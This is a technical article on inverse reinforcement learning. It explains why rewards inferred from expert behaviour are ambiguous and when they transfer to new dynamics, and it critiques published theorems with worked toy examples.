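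Under this assumption, they call the changes that the expert's policy cannot reveal optimality-preserving transformations. Choose any function Ψ that assigns a number to each state, to serve as the new optimal value function. A new reward r' explains the same policy if

E[ r'(s,a,s') + γΨ(s') ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. The left-hand side is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The old best actions must therefore reach the new optimal value, while all other actions must fall short of it, by any amount.

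If each state has one best action, the learner can freely choose the n values of Ψ and the shortfalls of the n(k−1) other actions. These are nk numbers, as many as a state-action reward contains, so the perfect expert's choices only impose inequalities and don't fix any of the numbers. In the S-A-B environment, rewards of 1 in A and 0.99 in B would explain those choices just as well as the true rewards of 1 and −1.

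Recordings of a perfect expert contain even less information than the full policy, because the expert never visits some states. For example, an expert who starts in S never enters B, and that is the only evidence about B. Even a learner who already knew the rewards in S and A could conclude only that the reward in B is below 1. An entropy-regularised expert, by contrast, eventually visits every reachable state.

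Real experts may not take all the optimal actions. A driver with two equally short routes home may always use the same one, and a learner who assumes that experts take every optimal action will wrongly conclude that the other route is worse. Skalse and colleagues consider this mistake mild if the purpose is to find a good policy, because it makes no bad action look optimal. Without the assumption, the learner could not rule out a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal.

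### When the ambiguity is harmless

A learner does not need to find the one true reward if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues turned this observation into a test. Let f(r) be the data that a reward r would produce if recording went on for ever, and let g(r) be what someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in a particular environment. The data are sufficient for this use if, for any two rewards,

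f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

The data determine a result only if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. If a change alters the result but not the data, processing the data cannot help, because anything computed from the data also stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues apply the test to next-state rewards, which bring an additional ambiguity. They call it S'-redistribution, where S' stands for the next state. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ differ by S'-redistribution if they have the same average for every state and action:

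Σ T(s'|s,a) r₁(s,a,s') = Σ T(s'|s,a) r₂(s,a,s').

In the can-collecting robot example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, searching with the original battery earns 1.5 on average. The battery dies one time in ten, so a reward of 15 when it dies and 0 when it lasts has the same average. A robot rewarded for letting its battery die would therefore search exactly as often as one rewarded for collecting cans. S'-redistribution also allows any reward for impossible moves, such as going straight from A to B in the S-A-B environment.

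On the grid of 100 squares with four moves, a next-state reward has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries, but the expert's policy still fixes only 300 numbers. Restricting the learner to state-action rewards removes S'-redistribution, because these rewards don't depend on the next state, but it leaves the n free numbers that Cao and colleagues identified. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so every potential-based shaping term can be written as a state-action reward.

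Even someone who knew all the action values of a known policy could not detect S'-redistribution. Those values determine the average reward for each action,

E[r(s,a,s')] = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')],

but not how the reward varies around that average. An entropy-regularised expert's policy reveals less, since it contains only differences between the action values in each state. Two rewards therefore explain the same policy when their action values differ by an amount Φ(s) that depends only on the state. Shaping one of the rewards with Φ makes the action values equal, and any difference that remains must be S'-redistribution. The table lists the results for unlimited data.

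| What the learner knows | Changes to the reward that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| Action values of a known policy | S'-redistribution |
| Policy of an entropy-regularised expert | S'-redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| Recordings of an entropy-regularised expert | The same, and any change to moves that the agent can never reach |
| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations |
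| Recordings of a perfect expert | Optimality-preserving transformations, with no restriction on which actions are best in states the expert never visits |

The results for the entropy-regularised expert also hold for another common model, the Boltzmann-rational expert. This expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA). Here A is the action's optimal advantage, not counting future entropy bonuses, and β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions.

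Every change in the table's second row is harmless if the new agent will act in the same environment. S'-redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return, and shaping shifts every policy's expected return from a given starting state by the same amount. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A reward learned from an entropy-regularised expert therefore ranks every policy correctly, including the mediocre ones that an agent passes through during training.

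There is no such guarantee with a perfect expert. Suppose S had a third action, c, which leads to a state C with a reward of 0 and then back to S. From best to worst, the actions are truly a, c, b. The perfect expert always chooses a, so a learned reward of −5 in C fits the data, although it ranks b above c. An agent trained on this reward will still choose a if it finds the optimal policy, but if its training stops short of that, it may settle on b, the worst action, instead of c. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a perfect expert's choices can leave the ranking of the other policies undetermined in any environment except one with a single state and two actions.

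These guarantees assume that the learner has the right model of the expert, but a wrong value of λ does not affect the ranking because it only rescales the reward. If the learner assumes twice the true λ, each reward that fits is twice one that fits under the true value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for an entropy-regularised expert, a wrong λ is the only kind of error in the model that always leaves the ranking correct. People are not exactly entropy-regularised, so for human demonstrations the guarantee is at best approximate.

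The ambiguity matters more when the aim is to find out what someone wants. Skalse and Abate distinguish this from imitation, where a reward need not match the expert's intentions as long as it produces the right behaviour. The myopic reward is an extreme case of such a reward. One standard form of IRL chooses the reward under which the expert comes closest to the best possible score. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that if the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of a set of policies, multiplied by λ, this method selects the same policy as behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. The learned reward is just the copied policy written as a reward. It reproduces the expert's behaviour in the original environment, but it contains no more information about the goal than the policy does and can fail in the same way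 when the dynamics change.

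## Why a shaped reward can fail when the environment changes

The 1999 shaping theorem holds for all transition dynamics: adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the best policy. Yet Fu and colleagues argue that a shaped reward can produce the wrong behaviour once the dynamics change. The two claims fit together because they concern different kinds of reward. The theorem covers shaping that uses the state the agent actually reaches. In the example that Fu and colleagues give, the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, so the shaping has to use the state to which the action led in the old environment:

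r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s,a) is the next state in a deterministic environment. If the action now leads somewhere else, r̂ still includes the potential of the old destination. Fu and colleagues word their general claim as if it also covered next-state rewards, and there it goes too far. A next-state reward that contains γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and no other error is safe under any dynamics.

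On a dry road, a car that brakes 30 metres before a junction stops at the line. A state-action reward learned on dry roads may give points for braking at 30 metres because doing so led to a good state. On ice, braking at the same distance takes the car into the junction but still earns the points.

State-action rewards are the usual output of IRL, and an expert's behaviour in one environment does not reveal how much shaping they contain.

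### Swapping the exits

In the S-A-B environment, a leads to A (true reward 1) and b leads to B (true reward −1), with γ at 0.9. Fu and colleagues use an undiscounted version of this environment in one of their proofs, with the potentials Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(S) = 0. With discounting, the state-action reward that contains this shaping is

- 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for a in S
- 0 + 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9 for b in S
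- 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 in A
- −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 0 in B.

The shaping has moved all the reward from states A and B to the actions that used to lead to them. This makes no difference in the original environment, where always choosing action a still returns 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74.

Now suppose a leads to B and b leads to A. An agent trained on the stored reward still gets 0.9 for choosing a, −0.9 for choosing b, and 0 in A and B. It chooses a, visits B every second step and earns a true return of about −4.74. Its return under the learned reward is still 4.74, so a developer who monitored only that number would see no problem.

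If the shaping instead depends on the state actually reached, the agent gets 0.9 for arriving in A and −0.9 for arriving in B. It switches to b and earns a true return of 4.74. The table compares these rewards after the swap with the reward from the earlier example, whose potential is 10 in B and 0 elsewhere.

| Reward used to train the new agent | a in S | b in S | In A | In B | Choice in S | True return |
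|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | b | 4.74 |
| Shaped by the state actually reached | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | b | 4.74 |
| Same shaping, stored as a state-action reward | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | a | −4.74 |
| Potential of 10 in B, stored as a state-action reward | 0 | 9 | 1 | −11 | b | 4.74 |

The last reward leads to the right choice only by luck. It favours b because b used to lead to B, where the potential was high, and b happens to be the better action after the swap. Suppose instead that a still leads to A, but the door to B has jammed, so b leaves the agent in S. The agent can collect 9 points at every step without ever losing the 11 points for leaving B. It stays in S for ever and earns a true return of 0, although it could have earned 4.74.

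Let x be the reward for a in S minus the reward for b in S, and let y be the reward in A minus the reward in B. In the original environment, the agent's preference for a over b is x + 0.9y, which is 1.8 for both the true reward (x = 0, y = 2) and the first stored reward (x = 1.8, y = 0). After the swap, the preference is x − 0.9y, which is −1.8 for the true reward and 1.8 for the stored one. The old behaviour could not rule out the stored rewards because it revealed only x + 0.9y, while the new agent's choice depends on x − 0.9y. Villin and colleagues' general condition is that a reward learned in one environment transfers to another only if the parts of the reward that behaviour reveals in the two environments overlap enough.

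### The size of the error

When transitions are random, a state-action reward stores the average potential of the next state:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Let T' be the new dynamics. Adding and subtracting the average potential under T' gives

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + [γ Σ T'(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a))Φ(s').

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping for the new environment, so it does not affect the best policy. The last part is the residue:

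δ(s,a) = γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a))Φ(s').

The new agent therefore behaves as if its reward were r + δ. The residue δ is zero wherever the dynamics have stayed the same or the change only moves probability between states with the same potential. In the swapped S-A-B environment, δ is 0.9 × (1 − (−1)) = 1.8 for a and −1.8 for b. This derivation assumes that the true reward r(s,a) stays the same. If the true reward depends on the next state, as it does for the can-collecting robot with a worn battery, its average changes too and adds a second error.

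The total variation distance between T and T' for a given state and action is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is the amount of probability that has moved from some next states to others, so it is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the old and new next states do not overlap. Moving one unit of probability can change the average potential by at most the range of Φ, its highest value minus its lowest. Therefore

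|δ(s,a)| ≤ γ × (total variation distance) × (max Φ − min Φ).

Let ε be the largest value of this bound over all states and actions. The residue can change a policy's return by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

At worst, the residue makes the agent's policy look better by this amount and makes the truly best policy look worse by the same amount. This gives

loss ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

For the swapped exits, ε is 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8 and the bound is 36, but the actual loss is 9.47. The bound is loose partly because it allows for an error at every step, while the residue affects only S, which the agent visits every second step.

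Smaller changes may do no harm. Suppose each action in S leads to the wrong state with probability p, so that p = 1 is the full swap. The stored reward favours a by 1.8 for every p. The true advantage of a over b is 1.8 × (1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of up to 3.6, but the agent still chooses a, the better action, and loses nothing.

That reassurance depends on the size of the potentials, which the expert's behaviour does not limit. Let Φ(B) be 100 and the other potentials 0, so that the stored reward is 90 for b in S and −101 in B. Suppose the door to B now jams 2% of the time. Under the learned reward, always choosing b returns about 4.88 and always choosing a returns 4.74, because the agent occasionally collects the 90 without then receiving the −101. The agent therefore chooses b, and its true return falls from 4.74 to about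 −4.69. With larger potentials, even rarer jams would cause the same failure.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their own earlier proof that a reward learned from one expert, with no restriction on its form, cannot transfer exactly to all the dynamics in any neighbourhood of the old ones, however small. They then show what a learner can still guarantee by limiting the size of the candidate rewards and accepting some loss. Their measure of change is geometric. A state-action reward for n states and k actions is a point in a space with nk dimensions, and the shaping terms for a given environment form an n-dimensional plane in that space. Changing the dynamics tilts this plane. If θ is the largest angle between the old and new planes, and the learned reward explains the expert perfectly, then

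loss ≤ 2D² sin²θ / η,

where D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards and η is a constant that depends on the entropy bonus. The angle is small whenever the two sets of transition probabilities are close. In the S-A-B environment, the full swap tilts the plane by about 65 degrees, and a swap that happens 10% of the time tilts it by about 5.5.

For small changes, this bound shrinks with the square of the change, while 2ε/(1−γ) shrinks only in proportion to it. This is because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider entropy-regularised agents, which shift gradually from one action to another. With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, an agent with the true reward would choose action a about 81% of the time, while an agent with the stored reward would choose it 86% of the time. This difference lowers the return, including the entropy bonus, by about 0.045. Doubling the change to p = 0.2 raises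 the loss to about 0.20, roughly four times as much.

A theorem in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) gives a less favourable bound on the performance gap from reusing a reward under new dynamics. One of its terms grows with the square root of the distance between the old and new dynamics, so a change 100 times smaller makes that term only 10 times smaller. These results do not conflict, because they are all upper limits, and the actual loss may be well below any of them.

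### A learned advantage copies the old policy

The most helpful potential in a single environment is the optimal value function V*. Shaping with it turns the average reward for each action into that action's advantage, so a state-action reward that stores this potential consists of the advantages under the old dynamics. After the swap in the S-A-B environment, this reward still penalises b by 1.80, so the agent chooses a and loses 9.47, as it did with the simpler potential.

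An agent trained with the old advantages as its reward repeats the old best actions in every environment. In each state, the old best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the highest reward available in every state is 0, the best policy is to always choose an action with a reward of 0. No policy can have a return above 0, because no reward is positive, and always choosing such an action gives a return of exactly 0. The proof does not depend on where actions lead, so it holds under any dynamics.

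This reward favours the actions that worked in the old environment without representing the goal they served. In the driving example, it penalises any departure from braking at 30 metres and attaches no value to stopping before the junction. Training a new agent on it is an indirect way of copying the expert's best actions, and Knox and colleagues point out that one could skip the training and pick the action with the highest reward in each state. The reward does no harm if the old actions are still the best ones, but the copied policy would then have worked too.

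The same happens with the log-probabilities of an entropy-regularised expert, the myopic reward λ log π(a|s). If the new agent trains with the same entropy bonus, its best policy is again π, whatever the dynamics. To check this, set all the values to zero in the equation for an entropy-regularised agent:

λ log Σ exp( (λ log π(a|s) + γ × 0)/λ ) = λ log Σ π(a|s) = 0.

The equation holds in every state, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent repeats even the expert's mistakes at their old rate. In the swapped environment with λ = 1, it enters B 86% of the time.

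Learning methods can produce this reward unintentionally. Fu and colleagues proved that when a simple version of their method learns an unrestricted state-action reward, that reward converges to the expert's log-probabilities. They call such a reward "heavily entangled" with the dynamics, because it judges each action by what was best in the training environment. They tested this in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. The state-action reward they recovered was a shaped advantage. When they replaced the transition probabilities with new random ones, a policy trained on this reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. Copying the expert's actions should give roughly the same result, since an action that was best under the old random transitions is no more likely than any other to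 be best under the new ones.

The residue bound is weak for an advantage because the potential, V*, can be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, V* can range from 0 to 100. Moving just 1% of the probability can give a residue of 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99, about as large as the highest true reward. The bound on the loss is then 198, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is informative only if less than about half a percent of the probability moves.

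### Next-state rewards can be arbitrary

Learning a next-state reward r(s,a,s') does not solve the problem, even though shaping is safe when it depends on the state actually reached. Next-state rewards also allow S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the average reward for each action the same under the old dynamics. This change cannot be detected from the old behaviour, but it can alter the average reward under new dynamics.

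Skalse and colleagues proved that it can do so without limit. Choose any number L(s,a) for each state and action. For any true reward r₁, there is a reward r₂ that differs from r₁ only by S'-redistribution under the old dynamics T and satisfies

Σ T'(s'|s,a) r₂(s,a,s') = L(s,a)

for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The two rewards produce the same expert behaviour in the old environment, yet r₂ can have any average at all wherever the dynamics are different.

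The proof handles each state and action separately. The rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations: their average under T must equal the average of r₁, and their average under T' must equal L(s,a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because both sum to 1, so the equations are independent and always have a solution.

The can-collecting robot shows how this works. Searching earns 1.5 on average with the original battery, which lasts nine times in ten. Suppose a learner wants it to be worth 10, instead of the true −0.5, with the worn battery that lasts half the time. If u is the reward when the battery lasts and w is the reward when it dies, the equations are

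0.9u + 0.1w = 1.5 and 0.5u + 0.5w = 10.

The solution is u = −0.625 and w = 20.625. This reward fully matches the robot's behaviour on the original battery, but it would make the robot search on the worn one.

This can still happen when the change is smaller, but the rewards must be more extreme. If the new battery lasts 89% of the time instead of 90%, the solution is u = −83.5 and w = 766.5. The solution is even simpler in a deterministic environment. In the original S-A-B environment, action a could not lead from S to B, so the old behaviour contains no information about the reward for that move. After the swap, a always leads from S to B.

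*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* strengthens the result by showing that, even if the dynamics change in only one state, two rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as possible in the new environment, by a measure based on how they rank policies. The article gives the example of a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. An agent that tries to move right lands on the square to its right or on one of the two squares diagonally above and below that side, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. One possible reward gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonal squares on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for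 trying to move right, −1 for trying to move left and 0 for up or down. If the grid stops being slippery, every move goes straight, so the agent moves right under the first reward and left under the second.

These results assume that the reward may depend on the next state. Restricting the learner to state-action rewards avoids arbitrary rewards, but the learned reward can still contain shaping left over from the original environment. Restricting it to state-only rewards can rule out both problems under further conditions.

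The results also put no limit on how large or contrived a reward may be. They show that the data do not rule out a harmful reward, but not that a particular learning method will find one. A method biased towards small rewards would be unlikely to produce −83.5 and 766.5 when 2 and −3 fit just as well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a bias towards simple rewards could help if the true reward is probably simple. Any confidence in the transferred reward then comes from that assumption, because the old behaviour fits both rewards equally well.

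## When a state-only reward transfers to every environment

A state-action reward can include a shaping term that varies with the action. Fu and colleagues therefore proposed learning a state-only reward, which doesn't depend on the action. Such a reward can still contain shaping, but only if the shaping term γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state. Only the first part of this term can depend on the action, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. If only constant potentials meet this condition in the training environment, the learned reward is the true reward plus a constant.

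The argument works only if the true reward is state-only too, as it is in the S-A-B environment.

### The theorem and its proof

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. Their Theorem 5.1 gives a condition on the training environment under which a learned state-only reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

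Let r(s) be the true reward and r'(s) a learned reward that explains the same entropy-regularised expert. As Cao and colleagues showed, two such rewards differ only by shaping, averaged over the next state:

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so E[Φ(s')] cannot depend on it either. In a deterministic environment, this means that all the states the agent can reach from s in one step have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked. They also count two states as linked if a chain of such pairs connects them. If every state is linked to every other, Φ has the same value c everywhere and

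r'(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c.

Fu and colleagues call an environment with this property decomposable, and Cao and colleagues renamed it reward-decomposable.

The constant is harmless under any dynamics as long as the task never ends, but this is not guaranteed in new environments where the task can end. Suppose the learned reward is 2 points too low in every state, and the new S-A-B environment has a door in S through which the agent can leave for good. Under the true reward, the agent should stay and collect 4.74. Under the learned reward, staying returns 4.74 − 2/(1 − 0.9) = −15.26 and leaving returns −2, so the agent leaves.

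The proof also relies on the expert's mistakes, because a perfect expert's choices fit many more rewards, including the earlier example of 1 in A and 0.99 in B. If a new environment blocks the way to A and leaves a choice between visiting B and staying in S, an agent with this reward keeps visiting B. Its true return is −4.74, whereas staying in S would return 0.

### A state-only reward that still hides shaping

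The S-A-B environment does not satisfy this condition. A and B are linked because the agent can move to either one from S. From A or B it can move only to S, so nothing links S to the other two. The potential must be the same in A and B but can have any value in S.

Let the potential be 1 in A and B and 0 in S. The shaping term is then 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 in S and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 in both A and B. Adding it to the true rewards of 0, 1 and −1 gives 0.9 in S, 0 in A and −2 in B. This is a state-only reward, and it explains the expert's behaviour exactly as well as the true one. Always choosing a still returns 4.74 and always choosing b still returns −4.74.

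Suppose that in a new environment b leaves the agent where it is, while a works as before. The table shows the returns for an agent that starts in S.

| Plan | Return under the learned reward | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in S | 9 | 0 |
| Go to A and stay there | 0.9 | 9 |
| Keep moving between S and A | 4.74 | 4.74 |

The agent stays in S forever and earns a true return of 0, although it could have earned 9. This happens even though its reward is state-only and was learned from unlimited data on the kind of expert the theory assumes.

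The learned reward adds 0.9 points in S and deducts 1 point in A or B. In the training environment, an agent in S always enters A or B at the next step, so the two changes cancel exactly after discounting. Once the agent can stay in S, it gets the 0.9 points without the deduction. Cao and colleagues show that similar changes to the reward are possible whenever reward-decomposability fails. In every such case, some set of states S₁, which doesn't include all states, is occupied exactly when the agent was in some other set S₀ one step earlier. Adding any number x to the reward in S₀ and subtracting x/γ from the reward in S₁ leaves behaviour unchanged. In the example, S₀ contains only S, S₁ contains A and B, and x is 0.9.

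Gleave and Toyer point out that the same thing can happen on an ordinary grid. If every action moves the agent to an adjacent square, and the squares are coloured like a chessboard, the agent alternates between white and black. Each square is then linked to all the squares of its own colour and to none of the other. A learner could therefore raise the reward on all white squares and lower it on all black ones without changing the expert's behaviour. A "stay" action removes the ambiguity because the agent can then reach both colours from the same square. Walls can also remove it if an agent that walks into one stays where it is, since the agent can then reach either colour from a square beside a wall.

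The same repair works in S-A-B. Suppose that during training the expert has a third action, "stay", which leads to S from every state. From S it can now reach all three states, so all three must have the same potential. With λ = 1, an expert with the true reward chooses "stay" in S about 29% of the time, while one with the rewards 0.9, 0 and −2 chooses it about 55% of the time, so an observer can now tell the two rewards apart.

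The condition is hard to check by eye in larger environments. Fu and colleagues wrote that all the environments in their experiments satisfy it. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds in standard benchmarks such as Atari games or tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for virtual robots.

### The choice of action has to make a difference

The original definition counts two states as linked if some state can lead to both with positive probability in one step, and it does not mention actions. In a deterministic environment, the agent must be able to choose between the two linked states, but in a random one, a single action may lead to either. The proof requires only that the average potential of the next state be the same for every action, so it does not follow that all possible next states have the same potential.

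Cao and colleagues give an extreme counterexample. In an environment with only one action, every transition may be possible, so that all states are linked. But the expert has no choices to make, so watching it reveals nothing about the reward.

A less extreme case is an S-A-B environment in which every action fails 10% of the time and leaves the agent where it is. From S the agent can now end up in S, A or B, so all three states are linked under the original definition. Fu and colleagues even mention adding self-transitions, which are moves from a state to itself, as a way to satisfy their condition. But the average potentials of the next state are

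- 0.1Φ(S) + 0.9Φ(A) for action a in S
- 0.1Φ(S) + 0.9Φ(B) for action b in S.

These are equal whenever Φ(A) = Φ(B), regardless of Φ(S). The rewards 0.81 in S, 0.09 in A and −1.91 in B therefore explain the expert's behavior as well as the true rewards do. If b later means "stay", an agent with these rewards remains in S as before. Self-transitions help only if the agent can choose them.

Cao and colleagues replaced the links with an exact condition. Write the transition probabilities for each action a as a matrix T(a), with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Pick one action a₀ for comparison and let

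ΔT(a) = T(a) − T(a₀).

Multiplying this matrix by the list of potentials gives, for each state, the change in the expected potential of the next state when the agent takes a instead of a₀. Shaping with a potential leaves a state-only reward state-only exactly when this change is zero in every state for every action, which means the potential lies in the kernel of every matrix ΔT(a). By Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues, the expert's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant vectors are the only vectors that lie in all these kernels.

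The proof of one direction is the same as above. The other direction holds because a non-constant potential must change the reward by a non-constant amount. In the state where Φ is highest, the shaping term is at most −(1 − γ) max Φ. In the state where Φ is lowest, the term is at least −(1 − γ) min Φ, which is larger. The two rewards therefore differ by more than a constant, and the behaviour does not determine which is right.

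S-A-B has one matrix to check, T(b) − T(a). With columns ordered S, A, B, its row for S is (0, −1, 1) and its other rows are zero. Its kernel contains every potential with Φ(A) = Φ(B), including the example's 0, 1, 1. The "stay" action adds a second matrix whose row for S is (1, −1, 0). This also requires Φ(S) = Φ(A), so only constant potentials remain.

Corollary 4 gives two cases in which the simpler test with linked states is enough. If the environment is deterministic, a state-only reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the environment is reward-decomposable. The same is true of a random environment if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states. Linearly independent means that no action's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. In S-A-B with failures, S has three possible next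 states but only two actions, so the corollary does not apply.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, states the exact condition without matrices, which is that the shaping term depends on the state alone only if the potential is constant. Kang lists deterministic dynamics among the requirements for recovering a reward by the method of Fu and colleagues, and warns that random transitions can bring the ambiguity back. Randomness alone does not bring it back. If actions a and b in S lead to the wrong state with probability p, the condition still forces Φ(A) = Φ(B) unless p is one half, which makes the two actions identical.

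With limited data, an environment that only just meets the condition is little better than one that fails it. Suppose the "stay" action in S works 1% of the time and otherwise leads to A. The condition holds, because even a 1% chance of staying requires Φ(S) = Φ(A). But giving the expert the rewards 0.9, 0 and −2 instead of the true ones affects its behaviour only as much as a bonus of 0.009 for choosing "stay". With λ = 1, the bonus changes the probability of "stay" by about 0.2 percentage points, and detecting that change reliably would take on the order of 100,000 recorded visits to S. Cao and colleagues express this generally using singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix responds to different inputs. If a non-constant potential produces almost no response, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

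The same equations offer a partial check on the assumption that the true reward is state-only. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only explanation of a policy exists if and only if some function v satisfies

λ log( π(a|s)/π(a₀|s) ) = γ( E[v(s') | s,a] − E[v(s') | s,a₀] )

for every state and action. In S-A-B, both actions lead from A to S, so an expert in A must choose them equally often. If it chose a 80% of the time, no state-only reward could explain why. Passing the check is weaker evidence. An expert who received 0.9 for choosing a in S, −0.9 for choosing b and nothing in A or B would behave just like the S-A-B expert and pass, although its reward depends on the action.

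### Next-state rewards that are also safe

Theorem 5.2 of Fu and colleagues states a converse, that a reward r'(s,a,s') must be state-only if it is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a different learning method, repeats both theorems to support the claim that the rewards learned by its method transfer.

As stated, the converse, that a reward must be state-only to transfer to every environment, contradicts the 1999 shaping theorem. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a state-only reward makes it depend on the next state but leaves its optimal policies unchanged under all dynamics. Gleave and Toyer prove the same result for entropy-regularised agents.

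Fu and colleagues' proof is mistaken because it shows only that swapping the exits of S makes one action-dependent reward fail, whereas the theorem requires every action-dependent reward to fail.

The claim that a disentangled reward must be state-only is true for state-action rewards if the true reward is state-only. Suppose every action in a state has the same effect. Then all actions are equally good under the true reward, and they must also be equally good under a disentangled reward r'(s,a). Since the future is the same after every action, the immediate rewards must be equal, so r' does not depend on the action.

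The small environments used to prove the second half of the 1999 theorem can also be used to prove a corrected version of this theorem for next-state rewards. If the learned reward differs from the true reward by anything other than potential-based shaping, an entropy-regularised agent behaves differently under the two rewards in at least one of those environments. A next-state reward is therefore disentangled with respect to all dynamics exactly when it is the true reward plus potential-based shaping.

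A learner that infers a next-state reward from the expert's behaviour in one environment cannot ensure that its only error is shaping of this kind, because that behaviour cannot rule out S'-redistribution. Requiring a state-only reward rules it out, which is a better argument for the restriction than Theorem 5.2.

### The rank condition

A later line of work tries to replace the links with a condition on a single matrix. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, average the transition probabilities over the expert's choices:

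P(s'|s) = Σ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a), summed over the actions a.

With n states, their condition is

rank(P − I) = n − 1,

where I is the identity matrix and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant. They consider the original one too restrictive and hard to verify.

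Both papers start from the correct equation. If b(s) is the difference between the learned and the true reward, then

b(s) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for every action.

They then average over the expert's actions and write the result as (γP − I)Φ = b. Next, they consider the same equation with b replaced by zero. They argue that as γ approaches 1, the rank condition leaves this equation with only constant solutions, so Φ and b must both be constant.

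This does not follow. The equation with zero on the right describes how much two potentials can differ if they produce the same b. It does not restrict b, which is unknown. Any potential Φ satisfies the averaged equation for some b, because one can choose Φ first and calculate b from it. The requirement that the answer be the same for each action restricted Φ, but averaging over the actions discards that requirement. The limit is also a problem, because for any γ below 1 the matrix γP − I has full rank n, so the version of the condition with γ in it never holds.

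The rank of P − I equals n minus the number of closed groups of states. An agent following the expert's policy can get from any state in a closed group to any other state in it, but can never leave the group. The rank condition therefore holds whenever there is exactly one closed group, even if the agent's actions don't affect the next state.

S-A-B is a counterexample. An expert who always chooses action a moves between S and A forever, so there is one closed group, and the rank is 2, as required. The rank is also 2 for this environment's entropy-regularised expert. Yet the rewards 0.9, 0 and −2 explain that expert's behaviour and fail when action b is changed to mean "stay". Bringing γ closer to 1 does not fix this. At γ = 0.99 the misleading rewards are 0.99, 0 and −2, and the agent stays in S for a true return of 0 when it could have had 99.

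Transfer fails even more clearly in an environment where all actions have identical transitions. Suppose both actions in S lead to A or B with equal probability. The rank is still 2, but the expert chooses at random under every state-only reward, so a learner cannot tell whether A is better than B. A reward of −1 in A and 1 in B fits the expert's behavior perfectly. If the exits later work as in the original S-A-B environment, an agent with this reward always goes to B.

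The condition is not necessary either. Zhang and colleagues discuss a three-state environment in which the agent stays forever in the first or third state once it gets there, and moves from the middle state to each of the three with probability one third. There are two closed groups, so the rank is 1, and they conclude that the reward is not recoverable. But P does not show what the individual actions do. Suppose the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, and the expert chooses them equally often because all states are equally good. All three states are then linked, and the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. If instead every action gives the same random outcome, P is unchanged but the behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

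| Three-state environment | Rank of P − I | Rank condition | Reward recoverable up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-A-B | 2 | Holds | No |
| S-A-B with a "stay" action | 2 | Holds | Yes |
| S-A-B with identical actions | 2 | Holds | No |
| Two resting states, three distinct actions in the middle | 1 | Fails | Yes |
| Two resting states, identical actions in the middle | 1 | Fails | No |

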